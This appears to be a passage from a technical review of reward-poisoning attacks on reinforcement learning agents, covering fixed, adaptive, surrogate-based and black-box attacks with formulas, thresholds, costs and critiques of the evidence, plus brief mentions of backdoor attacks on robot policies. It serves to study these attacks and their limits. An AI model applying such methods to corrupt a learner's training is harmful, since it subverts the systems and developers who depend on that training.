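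Only those departures add to the attack's cost, by at most 1.1 each. The average cost per step is at most 0.11 after ten thousand steps and 0.011 after a million. Over that span, the upper bound on the total cost rises from 1,100 to 11,000, more slowly than the number of steps.

For learners that maximise average reward without discounting, Rakhsha and colleagues proved the general version. The expected share of steps on which the learner departs from the target is at most

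$$\frac{\mu_{\max}}{\epsilon\, T}\left(\mathbb{E}[\text{Regret}(T)] + 2\max_s |V(s)|\right)$$

after $T$ steps, where $\mu_{\max}$ is the largest of the neighbours' $\mu(s)$. Multiplying this by the largest reduction gives a limit on the average cost. The learner's algorithm appears only through its regret, and a better learner makes the attack cheaper.

This result depends on leaving the rewards for the target actions unchanged. In the two-state example, an attacker could halve the largest change by adding 0.55 to the reward for each target action and subtracting 0.55 from the reward for staying in state 2. The target policy would still be best by the required margin. But a learner that adopts it will stay in state 1 and collect the extra 0.55 at nearly every step, so after a million steps the attacker will have changed the rewards by more than half a million in total.

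Simulations on a chain of four states support this. The learner was UCRL, a no-regret algorithm, and the attacker wanted it to go right in every state. When the attacker left the target actions alone, the learner adopted the target policy and the average cost kept falling. When the attacker did not, the total cost grew in proportion to time. The extended version repeats the test with a Q-learner that takes a random action with a small fixed probability. The averages then fell before levelling off, because the learner keeps departing from the target as it explores and the attacker has to punish each departure.

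An attacker who knows the environment can compute the attack quickly. Computing the penalties took 0.0003 seconds for the four-state chain and 0.6 seconds for a chain of 100 states. Altering transitions instead of rewards is harder and may be impossible. If every state and action earns the same reward, no change to the transitions can make one policy better than another. On the four-state chain, Rakhsha and colleagues found that no transition attack could work when they required a margin above 0.85.

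### Reading the learner's Q-table

The penalties above do not change during training. *Adaptive Reward-Poisoning Attacks against Reinforcement Learning* studies what an attacker gains by also observing the learner's estimates and adjusting each false reward to them. The learner uses Q-learning, and the attacker may change each reward by at most $B$.

Some limits are too tight for any attacker. The most one can do to inflate an estimate is to add $B$ at every step for ever, which is worth $B + \gamma B + \gamma^2 B + \dots = B/(1-\gamma)$. Whatever the attacker does, the learner's estimates eventually satisfy

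$$Q^*(s,a) - \frac{B}{1-\gamma} \le Q_t(s,a) \le Q^*(s,a) + \frac{B}{1-\gamma}$$

To reverse the order of two actions, the attacker can raise one value estimate and lower the other, each by at most $B/(1-\gamma)$. If the actions' true values differ by $g$, the attacker fails whenever $B < (1-\gamma)g/2$. When $g$ is the smallest gap between the best and second-best action in any state, the learner still ends up with the best policy if $B$ is below this threshold. When $g$ is the largest gap that the target policy has to overcome, an attacker below the threshold cannot enforce that policy, but may still do some damage.

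A fixed attack is certain to work if the attacker can change each reward by more than $(1+\gamma)g/2$, where $g$ is the same largest gap. The same factors appear in the cost bounds of Ma and colleagues. Between the lower limit and this one, the theory doesn't determine whether an attack will succeed. In the two-state example the largest gap is 1.5, so no attacker held below 0.375 per step can enforce the target policy, and success is certain above 1.125. The attack that changes rewards by 0.55 falls between these limits and works.

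*Adaptive Reward-Poisoning Attacks against Reinforcement Learning* illustrates the thresholds on a chain of five states with a goal at the right-hand end. Each move gives a reward of -0.1, and reaching the goal gives 1. The attacker wants the learner to walk into the wall whenever it is in the leftmost state. Both impossibility thresholds are 0.0069 here, and a fixed attack is certain to succeed above 0.132. The attacks also succeeded at 0.1 in simulations, so the upper threshold is conservative. The guarantees assume that the learner's step size shrinks on a particular schedule, but the simulations kept it at 0.9.

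The attack can take a very long time to succeed, though. The learner cannot adopt the target action in the leftmost state until it has visited that state, and under both the best policy and the target policy it moves right from every other state. It therefore reaches the leftmost state only through a run of random moves to the left. With an exploration rate of 0.1, each such move has a probability of 0.05, and each state added to the chain multiplies the expected time to get there by about 19.

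The *Fast Adaptive Attack* gets around this by steering the learner to the target states. It begins with the target state farthest from the start and temporarily rewards actions that lead there. At each step, it uses the Q-table and the step size to calculate the exact false reward that will give the desired action the highest Q-value after the next update. Once the learner has adopted the target action in that state, the attack moves on to the next target state, choosing routes that don't disturb the target actions already learned.

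In grid-like environments, the time an adaptive attack needs is at most polynomial in the number of states, as long as the attacker cares about only a few of them. The bound grows exponentially with the number of target states, so it is weak when the attacker wants to dictate behaviour everywhere. The corresponding theorem for fixed attacks gives only an exponential upper limit, which doesn't prove that they are slow. The evidence for a real gap comes from chains of 3 to 12 states, with changes of up to 2 allowed. The time needed by the best fixed attack grew roughly exponentially with the chain's length, while the time needed by the adaptive attacks grew linearly.

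On the five-state chain, a fixed attack that could change each reward by at most 0.2 left the learner off target for 9,430 of the first 100,000 steps, averaged over 1,000 runs. The Fast Adaptive Attack, which could change each reward by up to 1, left it off target for 30.4 steps. Most of that difference comes from reading the Q-table rather than from the looser limit, since fixed attacks improved only slightly when they too could change rewards by 1. At a limit of 0.1, adaptive attacks did no better than fixed ones, because an attacker who knows what reward would tip the next update gains nothing if it isn't allowed to give a reward that large.

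The best adaptive attack needed only 13 steps. The researchers found it by treating the attack as a reinforcement learning problem in which the attacker's "environment" is the learner and its surroundings. They applied TD3, a standard deep reinforcement learning algorithm, starting from the Fast Adaptive Attack. Without that starting point, TD3 never achieved all the target actions in any of four tests. Even with it, the attacker trained for up to 5,000 episodes of 1,000 steps each. An attack that takes 13 steps on the real learner may therefore require millions of steps on a simulated one, so the attacker must be able to copy both the learner and the environment. An appendix extends the approach to a deep Q-network, where the attacker must also observe the network's parameters and its buffer of past experience.

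The MPI-SWS tutorial notes that faster, adaptive attacks may also be easier to detect, because the attacker gives different rewards for the same action at different times. The false rewards in a fixed attack are consistent and look like those of an ordinary environment.

### Which knowledge does which work

The terms in the penalty formula, $Q$, $V$ and $\mu$, follow from the rewards, the transitions and the target policy, so the penalties are the same for UCRL as for a Q-learner. An attacker that knows the environment can therefore calculate how large a change it needs. Knowing the learner helps it get results quickly but doesn't make the individual changes smaller, and on the five-state chain the fast attack relied on much larger changes than the fixed attack did. The roles of the two kinds of knowledge overlap a little, because the Fast Adaptive Attack needs a map of the environment to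 guide the learner through it, and a faster attack has fewer departures from the target policy to penalize.

An attacker who can't see inside the learner can still apply the fixed penalties and wait. Computing those penalties requires knowledge of the environment, but an attacker without it can choose penalties that are larger than necessary. *Reward Poisoning in Reinforcement Learning*, whose black-box attack estimates the formula from data, notes that any penalties at least as large as the formula's also make the target policy best. In the two-state example, subtracting 5 from the reward for each non-target action would work just as well as subtracting 0.1 and 1.1. An attacker who doesn't know the environment therefore makes larger changes to the rewards, but the attack still works unless a limit on the size of each change rules out the larger penalties.

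## Attacks that imitate the learner

The Fast Adaptive Attack reads the learner's Q-table to predict the effect of a false reward before sending it. An attacker who can't see inside the learner can try something similar with a *surrogate*, a copy of the learner that trains on the same experience. The attacker tests each change on the surrogate and hopes for *transfer*, meaning that the real learner responds in the same way. *Wild Patterns Reloaded* (2022), a survey of data poisoning, traces the idea to work in supervised learning by Nelson, Biggio and their colleagues, who introduced it for attackers who could not see a classifier's training data and had to collect similar data of their own.

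### Altered frames in Pong

*Vulnerability of Deep Reinforcement Learning to Policy Induction Attacks* (Behzadan and Munir, 2017) presented an early attack of this kind on deep reinforcement learning. Researchers already knew that tiny, carefully calculated changes to an image can make a classifier mislabel it, and that other classifiers often mislabel the same altered image. Behzadan and Munir expected both findings to hold for a deep Q-network (DQN), a neural network that estimates Q values. Their DQN estimated these values from the screen of the video game Pong.

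A DQN uses the Q-learning update, but takes the value of the next state from a second network, $\hat Q$, whose weights it periodically copies from the first. An attacker who alters the image of the next state can change which action has the highest value under $\hat Q$, and this error enters the learner's update.

The attacker first trains a target policy network on its own rewards and creates a surrogate DQN with random parameters. During the learner's training, it intercepts each new state and looks up the target policy's action. It uses the surrogate to calculate a small change to the pixels that makes this action look best. The surrogate trains on the altered record, and the learner receives the altered image. The attacker can change any pixel, within a limit on the total change, but cannot change the score.

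This attacker knows that the learner is a DQN, what its inputs look like, what rewards it receives and roughly how often it refreshes $\hat Q$. It doesn't know the network's architecture, although it can guess that a program that learns from images uses a convolutional network. Behzadan and Munir suggested that an attacker who didn't know the rewards could infer them from the learner's behaviour. The attacker also has to alter each image before the learner sees it, so it must either be fast enough or be able to delay the image.

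To measure transfer, the researchers trained a second Q-network with a similar architecture on the same stored experience. More than 70 per cent of the changes calculated on the first network also affected the second. These conditions favoured transfer, since an outsider might guess a quite different architecture. In the full attack, the attacker wanted the agent to lose, and the agent's reward soon fell below that of an unattacked agent and stayed there. *Models and Framework for Adversarial Attacks on Complex Adaptive Systems* (2017), a later paper on the same work, reports that the two agents' rewards diverged after 12 epochs of training. The attacker was still altering images while the researchers measured these rewards, so the drop combines lasting damage to the policy with the immediate effect of the altered images.

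### Predicting the next update

Sun and colleagues objected that this attack treats each action like a label in supervised learning and ignores how the action affects what the agent experiences next. Their method, Vulnerability-Aware Adversarial Critic Poison (VA2C-P), attacks policy-gradient learners.

Over $K$ updates, the attacker may poison at most $C$ batches and change each by at most $\epsilon$. For reward poisoning, $\epsilon$ limits the root-mean-square change within the batch. Because future batches don't exist yet, VA2C-P looks only one update ahead.

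Write $f$ for the learner's update rule, $\tilde\pi$ for the attacker's imitation of the policy, $\mathcal O$ for the genuine batch and $\check{\mathcal O}$ for a poisoned one. At iteration $k$ the attacker goes through these steps:

1. Intercept the batch and use its true rewards to train a value network, $V_\omega$.
2. *White-box version only:* copy the learner's parameters, $\tilde\pi \leftarrow \pi_k$.
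3. Predict the policy that the genuine batch would produce, $\pi' = f(\tilde\pi, \mathcal O)$.
4. Search for the most damaging batch within the limit $\epsilon$, and predict its result, $\check\pi' = f(\tilde\pi, \check{\mathcal O})$.
5. Send the poisoned batch if $\check\pi'$ differs enough from $\pi'$. Otherwise send the genuine one.
6. *Black-box version only:* update the imitation to match what was sent, with $\tilde\pi \leftarrow \check\pi'$ after a poisoned batch and $\tilde\pi \leftarrow \pi'$ after a genuine one.

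The white-box attacker corrects its imitation at every iteration, but the black-box attacker starts from its own random parameters and never checks its imitation against the learner's actions, even though it sees all of them. Its errors can therefore build up. Policy-gradient formulas also generally assume that the policy being updated chose the actions in the batch, which is true of the learner but only roughly true of the attacker's copy.

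The value network, or *adversarial critic*, helps an attacker without a target policy learn which actions are bad. The learner's own value estimates are unreliable for this because they come from poisoned data. VA2C-P scores a possible next policy by averaging

$$\frac{\check\pi'(a \mid s)}{\tilde\pi(a \mid s)}\,\left[G - V_\omega(s)\right]$$

over the batch, where $G$ is the true discounted return that followed the action. Suppose an action led to a return of 12 where the critic expected 10. If its probability is 0.4 and stays there, it contributes 2 to the average. If the poisoned update cuts the probability to 0.2, it contributes 1. The attacker looks for false rewards that make the average as low as possible. An attacker with a target policy minimises the distance to that policy instead.

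For the simplest policy-gradient algorithm, a formula gives the effect of each reward on the update. PPO has no such convenient formula, so VA2C-P changes one reward slightly, reruns the update on its copy of the learner, records the effect, and repeats this for every other reward in the batch. For an episode of 1,000 steps, the published procedure requires about 1,000 trial updates each time the attacker adjusts its false rewards.

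### Choosing which batches to poison

Some updates are easier to disrupt than others. Sun and colleagues measure this with the *stability radius*, the smallest change to a batch that can shift the resulting policy by more than a chosen amount $\delta$:

$$\phi_\delta(f, \pi, \mathcal O) = \inf\left\{\epsilon : \text{some } \check{\mathcal O} \text{ within } \epsilon \text{ of } \mathcal O \text{ gives } \max_s d\left[\pi'(\cdot \mid s), \check\pi'(\cdot \mid s)\right] > \delta\right\}$$

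Here $d$ measures the difference between two sets of action probabilities. If the radius is 0.3 for $\delta = 0.1$, no change smaller than 0.3 can shift the action probabilities in any state by more than 0.1. A small radius means the update is vulnerable.

They also proved that an attack below the radius can reduce the expected return by only a limited amount. If $A_{\max}$ is the largest difference between the value of an action and the value of its state, the loss is at most

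$$\frac{4\gamma\delta^2}{(1-\gamma)^2}\,A_{\max} + \frac{2\delta}{1-\gamma}\,A_{\max}$$

in a slightly simplified form. With $\gamma = 0.99$, as in their experiments, and $\delta = 0.01$, that comes to about $6A_{\max}$. The paper's main text mentions only the first term, but the second is larger when $\delta$ is below about 0.005.

This bound limits the harm from a small shift in policy, but a large shift isn't necessarily harmful, since the learner might switch between two equally good actions. VA2C-P still uses the size of the shift to decide when to attack, which is a reasonable rule of thumb but isn't guaranteed to work.

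In practice the attacker replaces the radius with an estimate of how far its best poisoned batch would shift the policy, averaged over the states in the batch. It compares this estimate with those for earlier batches. If it has 150 attacks left and 600 batches to go, it attacks when the estimate is in the top quarter of those so far.

### What the experiments found

Sun and colleagues tested VA2C-P on four policy-gradient algorithms (vanilla policy gradient, A2C, ACKTR and PPO) and averaged every result over ten random seeds. The five simulated environments ranged from CartPole, where the agent balances a pole, to HalfCheetah, where it controls a running robot. The policies were small networks with two layers of 64 units, and each training run lasted about 1,000 updates.

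The white-box version reduced the learner's rewards more than random poisoning did, whether it altered states, actions or rewards. Random poisoning sometimes helped the learner. In almost all cases, the white-box version also did more damage than a version that designed its false data the same way but chose batches at random, so the vulnerability estimate was useful despite its weak theoretical basis. An attacker who could alter whichever of the three data types was most vulnerable at the time did more damage than one limited to a single type.

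The black-box version also reduced the learner's reward, but by less than the white-box version. Sun and colleagues show this only in a graph, but Yinglun Xu and colleagues later published figures for the black-box version against PPO on Swimmer, a simulated swimming robot. Averaged over 600 episodes and ten runs, it cut the reward per episode from 30.07 to 25.49, about 15 per cent. Xu and colleagues' own attack, which uses no model of the learner, cut it to 14.75 under the same limits. They had an interest in making the rival method look weak and tested only one environment, but they used Sun and colleagues' code without changing its training or attack routines.

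Sun and colleagues also tried Behzadan and Munir's approach on policy-gradient learners, with the target policy of always going right. The attack failed in most cases, even though they gave it the learner's real parameters and allowed it much larger changes than they allowed VA2C-P. A Q-network takes its highest-rated action except when it explores, so an attack can change its usual choice by getting the target action rated slightly above the others. Policy-gradient learners usually choose actions at random according to their probabilities, so if the attack raises the target action's probability from 0.40 to 0.51, the agent still does something else 49 per cent of the time.

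### When the copy is wrong

In the black-box experiment, the attacker's imitation of the learner had different parameters but used the same update rule, so the experiment doesn't show what happens if the attacker imitates PPO and the learner uses A2C. An appendix to the paper describes a "tapping attacker" who knows only the learner's experience, but VA2C-P cannot run without some update rule to imitate.

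Evidence from supervised learning suggests that a mismatch between the surrogate and the real model weakens the attack. *Wild Patterns Reloaded* reports that poisoning works better when the two are similar in complexity, and that some attackers design their data against several models at once to reduce the risk of a mismatch. A more recent survey, *Data Poisoning in Deep Learning* (2025), notes that many attacks still rely on knowing a specific model or architecture, and lists transfer between models as a subject for future research.

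*An Adversarial Nested Bandit Approach for Neural Contextual Bandits* (Telikani and Gandomi, 2026) provides some of the closest recent measurements. A contextual bandit is a simpler reinforcement learner whose choices earn an immediate reward and do not affect the next situation. The attacker sees each option's features and the learner's choices, but not the rewards. It fits a surrogate model to the choices, refits it regularly, and alters the features to make a poor option look best.

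The surrogate assumes that the learner adds a bonus for uncertainty to its estimate of each option's reward, as the algorithm NeuralUCB does. On data from the review site Yelp, the attack succeeded 78.8 per cent of the time against NeuralUCB and 66.0 per cent against NeuralTS, which chooses partly at random. Telikani and Gandomi attribute the difference to that randomness. But the surrogate's assumption also fits NeuralTS less well, which could explain the difference too, and the comparison can't show which explanation is right.

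In their theory, if the best available surrogate's choice probabilities differ from the learner's by up to $\epsilon_{\text{mis}}$, the attacker's regret over $n$ attacks grows by at most $n\,\epsilon_{\text{mis}}$. They estimated the mismatch at 0.02, which adds at most 4 over 200 attacks, compared with about 50 from the attacker's own trial and error. A mismatch ten times as large would add at most 40.

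Fitting the surrogate to observed choices does not require knowing the learner's update rule, and refitting stops errors from building up. However, such a surrogate predicts only what the learner will choose now. VA2C-P has to predict how a batch of false data will change the learner, which requires knowing the update rule.

Two recent backdoor attacks on robots are also relevant to transfer. *State Backdoor* (2026) attacks models that turn camera images and instructions into movements. Its results varied by less than 5 per cent depending on which surrogate the attacker used to find the trigger. However, these models learn by copying recorded demonstrations, so the attacker doesn't have to predict a long series of updates from rewards. *When Backdoors Meet Partial Observability* (2026) attacks reinforcement learning on a real wheeled robot. The attack worked whether the learner used PPO or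 the related algorithm TRPO, though generally less well with TRPO. This suggests that an attacker may not need to know the algorithm, but it doesn't isolate the effect of using the wrong surrogate.

### The cost of imitation

Even with a good copy of the learner, VA2C-P has to hold back each batch while it searches for false data. In Yinglun Xu and colleagues' test on Swimmer, the black-box version took 7,049.5 seconds of computation for 600 episodes, or nearly 12 seconds per episode, while their own attack took 135.7 seconds in total. An operator might notice a delay of 12 seconds before every update.

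Learners that reuse old experience pose another difficulty. Sun and colleagues showed that VA2C-P can also reduce the rewards of SAC, which learns from random samples of stored experience, but they let the attacker alter each sample just before the learner used it. That requires access to the training process itself, well beyond access to the link between the agent and its environment.

It isn't clear that imitating the learner helps an attacker much. Xu and Singh (2023), in *Black-Box Targeted Reward Poisoning Attack Against Online Deep Reinforcement Learning*, compared the white-box version of VA2C-P with a simple penalty on actions that differ from the target policy's. They again used PPO on Swimmer, with a target policy that takes the same action in every state. The penalty worked about as well as VA2C-P and ran about 50 times faster, without a copy of the learner or any knowledge of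 its parameters.

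## Attacks that assume only a competent learner

If copying the learner helps so little, an attacker may not need to predict individual updates. Any competent learner will end up following whatever policy its observed rewards favour. Rakhsha and colleagues relied on this, but their attacker knew the environment's true rewards and transitions. An attacker without this knowledge must get it from the learners' experience or find a way to do without it.

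### The idea in a single state

*Data Poisoning Attacks on Stochastic Bandits* (Liu and Shroff, 2019) analyzes the simplest case, in which there is only one state and the learner repeatedly chooses between a few options. The attacker sees each choice and its reward, and lowers the reward for every option except the target. A constant penalty on an option works if and only if it is larger than the option's average reward minus the target's.

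The attacker doesn't know these leads, so it estimates them during training and allows for error. Suppose an option has averaged 0.7 so far and the target 0.4, and each average could be off by 0.1. The true lead could be as large as 0.5, so the attacker subtracts 0.5. As data accumulate, the margins of error shrink, and so does the amount subtracted.

In simulations of 100,000 rounds, this attack made three algorithms choose the target nearly all the time. Against an $\epsilon$-greedy learner, it required slightly more manipulation than an attack designed for that algorithm. Against UCB, which favours options it is still uncertain about, the attack required much more manipulation than the specialised one.

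A competent learner with one state tries every action, so the attacker gets its data without extra effort. With many states, the value of an action also depends on where it leads, and a learner seeking good rewards may rarely visit the states the attacker needs to know about. U2, the black-box attack in *Reward Poisoning in Reinforcement Learning*, addresses this by making the first learners explore.

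### The two phases of U2

U2 attacks $L$ learners that train one after another in the same environment, each for $T$ steps. They could be personal assistants that separately learn the same task. The attacker can replace any reward with any number.

It makes two assumptions about each learner. The number of clearly suboptimal actions the learner takes grows more slowly than $T$. By the end of training, the learner has also found a policy whose score is within $\alpha$ of the best, except with some small probability $\beta$. Learners with sublinear regret satisfy both, and the attacker doesn't need to know $\alpha$ or $\beta$. The attack then runs as follows:

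1. Replace every reward the first learner receives with a coin flip, 0 or 1 with equal probability, whatever the state and action. Record the genuine rewards and transitions.
2. When the learner finishes, work out which environments are consistent with the data so far. If they still differ too much, give the next learner coin flips too.
3. Once they are similar enough, calculate penalties that make the target policy the best one in all of them.
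4. Give every remaining learner its genuine rewards minus these penalties.

U2 still needs inputs including the states and actions, the distribution of starting states, the discount factor and a limit on the noise in the rewards. An attacker could observe or guess most of these, but the discount factor is usually a setting inside the learner.

### Why coin flips force exploration

When every reward is a fair coin flip, all policies are equally good. The learner still can't settle on one immediately, because it has no prior information that the coins are fair.

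For a state $s$ and action $a$, let $g$ be the smallest share of time that any policy taking $a$ in $s$ spends in $s$. Suppose two other environments differ from the original environment only in this coin, which comes up 1 with probability $\tfrac12 + \alpha/g$ in the first and $\tfrac12 - \alpha/g$ in the second. Every policy that takes $a$ in $s$ then scores at least $\alpha$ more than every policy that doesn't in the first environment, and at least $\alpha$ less in the second.

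A learner that rarely tries $a$ in $s$ sees almost the same data in all three environments, so it tends to make the same final choice in all three. If it chooses $a$, it is wrong in the environment with the unlucky coin, and if it doesn't, it is wrong in the one with the lucky coin. A learner that errs with probability at most $\beta$ in every environment must therefore try $a$ often enough to tell the coins apart, even when the coin is fair. The guaranteed number of tries is proportional to $(g/\alpha)^2$, so more accurate learners give the attacker more data.

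This argument depends on the rewards being random. If every other reward were exactly 0.5, the learner could identify an action that paid 0.54 after a single visit, so the argument would guarantee only that one visit.

In the two-state example, $g$ is 0.25 for moving out of state 2. For a learner with $\alpha = 0.01$ and $\beta = 0.001$, the two alternative coins come up 1 with probabilities of 54% and 46%. Telling them apart with an error rate of one in a thousand ordinarily takes about 1,500 tosses. The theorem guarantees only 17 visits, with probability 7/8, so its constants are very loose.

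The result also has a benign use. Researchers sometimes want an agent to map an environment before they have chosen its task, but it was unknown whether no-regret algorithms in general could do this. The proof shows that they can if their rewards are coin flips.

### From observations to penalties

After $N$ observations of a state-action pair, the attacker estimates its average reward and its transition probabilities. It keeps as plausible every environment whose rewards lie within $u/\sqrt N$ of the estimates and whose transition probabilities differ from them by at most $w/\sqrt N$ in total, where

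$$u = \sigma\sqrt{2\ln\frac{2SAL}{p}}, \qquad w = \sqrt{2\ln\frac{2SAL}{p} + 2S\ln 2}$$

Here $S$ and $A$ are the numbers of states and actions, $\sigma$ measures the noise in the rewards, and $p$ is the chance of error the attacker accepts. With probability at least $1-p$, the true environment stays in the plausible set throughout the exploration phase.

The attacker then applies the full-knowledge penalty formula with the most pessimistic values in the set:

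$$\hat\Delta(s,a) = \left[Q_{\text{high}}(s,a) - V_{\text{low}}(s) + \frac{\epsilon}{\mu_{\text{low}}(s)}\right]^+$$

The attack finds $V_{\text{low}}$ by repeating the Bellman update for the target policy, each time using the least favourable plausible reward and transition probabilities. The highest $Q$ and the lowest $V$ may come from different environments, so the penalty can be larger than any single plausible environment requires, but a larger penalty still works.

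The attacker stops exploring when it can guarantee that no penalty exceeds the full-knowledge one by more than a chosen amount $m$. If $N$ is the count for the least-observed pair, the condition is

$$2\,\frac{2u + 2\gamma \hat R\, w}{(1-\gamma)^2\sqrt N} + \left[\frac{\epsilon}{\mu_{\text{low}}} - \frac{\epsilon}{\mu_{\text{low}} + e_\mu}\right] \le m$$

where $\hat R$ is the widest plausible range of rewards and $e_\mu$ is the possible error in $\mu$. Stopping early means larger penalties later, and stopping late means ruining more learners.

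### Ten million observations, or a thousand

In the two-state example, the smallest penalties that work are 0.1 and 1.1. Suppose that there are 1,000 learners, with $\sigma = 1$, $p = 0.05$, a reward range of 1, $\epsilon = 0.05$ and $m = 0.1$. Then $u \approx 4.90$ and $w \approx 5.17$. The paper's upper limit on the observations needed is the largest of three terms, which in this case is

$$N_0 = \left(\frac{8u + 16\gamma R\, w}{(1-\gamma)^2\, m}\right)^2 = \left(\frac{39.2 + 41.4}{0.25 \times 0.1}\right)^2 \approx 10.4 \text{ million}$$

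for each of the four state-action pairs. The stopping rule uses the actual data and is less demanding. The left-hand side of the condition comes to about $122/\sqrt N$, which falls to 0.1 after roughly 1.5 million observations of each pair, or six million steps in all if the learners spread their visits evenly.

These are very large numbers for an environment that a person could map in a few minutes. They are large partly because U2 has to allow for random transitions, even though the transitions here are deterministic, and partly because the stopping rule uses a crude formula for how errors build up over time. An attacker who calculated upper and lower limits on the penalties directly from the plausible set could confirm that they were within 0.1 after about 160,000 observations of each pair.

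The discount factor has an even larger effect on $N_0$. Raising $\gamma$ from 0.5 to 0.9 increases $N_0$ to about 13 billion, and most practical learners use a $\gamma$ of at least 0.9.

However, the attacker needs this much data only to match the full-knowledge penalties closely. The amount required is proportional to $1/m^2$. With $m = 1$, which allows penalties up to 1 larger than necessary, the stopping rule is satisfied after about 16,000 observations of each pair. The largest penalty is then at most 2.1 instead of 1.2, and the attacker rarely has to apply it. The attacker therefore has little reason to insist on $m = 0.1$ unless something limits the size of each change.

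Six million steps is a modest number in a simulator. In a service where every step is a real person's response, the attacker would have to intercept millions of responses and replace each with noise before starting the main attack.

### The cost compared with full knowledge

The paper averages its combined cost measure over all learners and steps, with a charge of $\lambda$ for each departure from the target policy. With probability at least $1-4p$, which is 80 per cent in the example, the cost of U2 is at most

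$$\frac{k_0}{L}\left(\|R\|_\infty + \sigma\sqrt{2\ln\frac{2k_0T}{p}} + 1 + \lambda\right) + \left(\|\Delta^*\|_\infty + \lambda + m\right)\frac{\text{SubOpt}(T)}{T}$$

The first term bounds the attacker's loss from exploration. At most $k_0$ learners receive coin flips, so the attacker sacrifices at most a share $k_0/L$ of the learners. The bracket bounds the attacker's loss at any step by adding the largest genuine reward, its noise, a false reward of up to 1, and $\lambda$. The second term covers the remaining learners. $\|\Delta^*\|_\infty$ is the largest full-knowledge penalty, and $\text{SubOpt}(T)$ limits how often a learner departs from the target policy. An attacker who knew the environment would have the same bound without the first term and without $m$.

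Suppose each learner trains for a million steps, 10,000 of them off target, and $\lambda = 1$. The full-knowledge bound is then $2.1 \times 0.01 = 0.021$ per step, and U2's second term is 0.022. If six learners are enough for exploration, the first term adds at most 0.055, more than twice the second term. The true figure would be much lower, because the bound assumes the largest plausible noise at every step. Even so, most of the increase over the full-knowledge attack comes from the learners used for exploration at the start.

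Six learners is an optimistic figure based on even exploration. The theorem itself guarantees far less, since

$$k_0 = 8\ln\frac1p + \frac{4\alpha^2N_0}{\mu_{\min}^2}\cdot\frac{\ln(16SA) + 1.34\,\ell}{0.02\,\ell^2}, \qquad \ell = \ln\frac{1}{8SA\beta}$$

where $\mu_{\min}$ is the smallest share of time that any policy spends in any state, 0.25 in the example. For learners with $\alpha = 0.01$ and $\beta = 0.001$, $k_0$ is about 2.5 million, so the theorem says nothing useful about a population of 1,000. If the learners were a hundred times as accurate, $k_0$ would fall to about 270, and the attacker might still have to sacrifice a quarter of the population.

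Both terms go to zero as $L$ and $T$ grow, because $k_0$ rises only with the logarithm of $L$. The claim that U2 nearly matches the white-box attack therefore applies to very large populations and very long training runs.

### How realistic the assumptions are

U2 needs few enough states for learners to visit each one many times. The music recommender's state is a listening history, and hardly any two listeners share one, so the attacker would observe most state-action pairs at most once. An attacker could group similar histories, but the theorem doesn't cover that.

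Every policy must also visit every state. The two-state example meets this condition only because episodes sometimes begin in state 2. If they always began in state 1, an agent that stays there would never visit state 2, $\mu_{\min}$ would be zero, and the limits on the data and the cost would become infinite. Many ordinary tasks break this condition. For example, a robot can't visit the next room if its policy never opens the door.

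Another obstacle is that U2 needs more than one learner. If a company trains a single model, U2 has nothing to attack after the exploration phase. Repeated runs on one simulator, as in a search for good settings, come closer to what the theorem describes, but the developer sees the results of those runs. When the rewards are coin flips, a learner's average reward stays at one half however long it trains, and its final policy is arbitrary. A developer who saw this six times in a row would probably look at the reward data and find only zeros and ones, unrelated to the agent's actions.

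Real learners may not explore as the theory requires, either. *Adaptive Reward-Poisoning Attacks against Reinforcement Learning* found that a Q-learner exploring at random could take exponentially long to reach a distant state, and U2 cannot finish exploring until its learners have tried every action in every state. For deep reinforcement learning, *Universal Black-Box Targeted Reward Poisoning Attack Against Online Deep Reinforcement Learning* has no such formal guarantee and instead assumes that efficient algorithms mostly take the best actions or ones close to them. This seems fair for a learner that trains well, and it is enough to predict how one will respond to a penalty, but it doesn't imply that the learner will explore thoroughly when all rewards are noise.

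Experiments could show how much these problems matter, but the U2 paper and its appendices contain none. The abstract of *Reward Poisoning in Reinforcement Learning*, presented at a 2021 NeurIPS workshop, doesn't mention any either. The doctoral dissertation of one of U2's two lead authors, *Adversarial Learning in Sequential Decisionmaking* (Zhang, 2021), reports experiments on earlier poisoning attacks but has no chapter on U2. The evidence for U2 is therefore a proof whose constants are too loose to predict what would happen in practice.

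### Watching before attacking

A remark in the U2 paper describes a version that avoids most of these difficulties. If the attacker has already watched other learners train normally, it can build the plausible set from their data, skip the coin flips and penalise every later learner from the start. This version ruins no training runs and needs only one later learner. While watching, the attacker only needs to read data.

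However, unattacked learners avoid bad actions and so produce little data on them, and the penalties are only as precise as the data on the least-observed state-action pair. In the two-state example, moving out of state 2 reduces an unattacked learner's future reward by more than 1, so a learner with a regret of 1,000 after a million steps makes that move fewer than 1,000 times. The attacker would have to watch more than 1,500 such learners to reach the 1.5 million observations in the stopping rule, compared with about six if the learners chose their actions by coin flip.

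An attacker that accepts larger penalties needs far less data. The paper's formula limits how far the penalties can exceed the full-knowledge ones for a given amount of data, though it gives no limit below roughly 430 observations of each pair. With 1,000 observations of each pair, which two or three healthy learners could supply, the excess is at most about 4, so no penalty is larger than about 5.1. If the attacker can change rewards by about 5, the attack is far more practical than the ten million observations suggest, at least in a tiny environment with a low discount factor.

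### Attacking a single learner

Aguilar Escamilla and colleagues removed the need for a population. Their black-box attacker first gives rewards that make the target policy look best, so the learner starts following it during the exploration stage. The attacker uses the resulting data to estimate the target policy's Q function, then switches to penalising other actions. The total attack cost after $T$ episodes is on the order of $T^{3/4}$, or about 32,000 for a million episodes, before constants that depend on the size of the problem.

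The theorem requires a learner similar to UCRL, covers only a set of states that the permitted actions never lead out of, and assumes that the first stage succeeds. The limits on the false rewards also prevent the attacker from making up for poor knowledge with very large penalties.

Rangi, Xu and colleagues (2022), in *Understanding the Limits of Poisoning Attacks in Episodic Reinforcement Learning*, allowed rewards of any size and used exactly that freedom. They pointed out that U2 spends an amount proportional to $T$ on exploration and cannot work with a single learner. Much of that effort goes into learning the transitions, and their attacker never learns them. It assumes instead that a non-target action leads to the best rewards in the environment for the rest of the episode, and that the target action leads to the worst. At step $h$ of an $H$-step episode, it replaces the reward for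 any non-target action with

$$\mu_{\text{low}}(s, \pi^\dagger(s)) - \epsilon - (H-h)\left(\mu_{\text{highest}} - \mu_{\text{lowest}}\right)$$

In this formula $\mu$ is an average reward. The first term is a cautious estimate for the target action, and the bracket is the gap between the highest and lowest average rewards the attacker considers possible anywhere.

If episodes of the two-state example lasted ten steps, the false reward at the first step would approach $0 - 0.05 - 9 = -9.05$. Staying in state 2 really earns 1, so the attacker would change that reward by about 10, compared with 1.1 for an attacker who knows the transitions. For learners whose regret grows with the square root of $T$, the total amount of tampering grows at about the same rate, so over a million episodes it would be on the order of 1,000, before constants.

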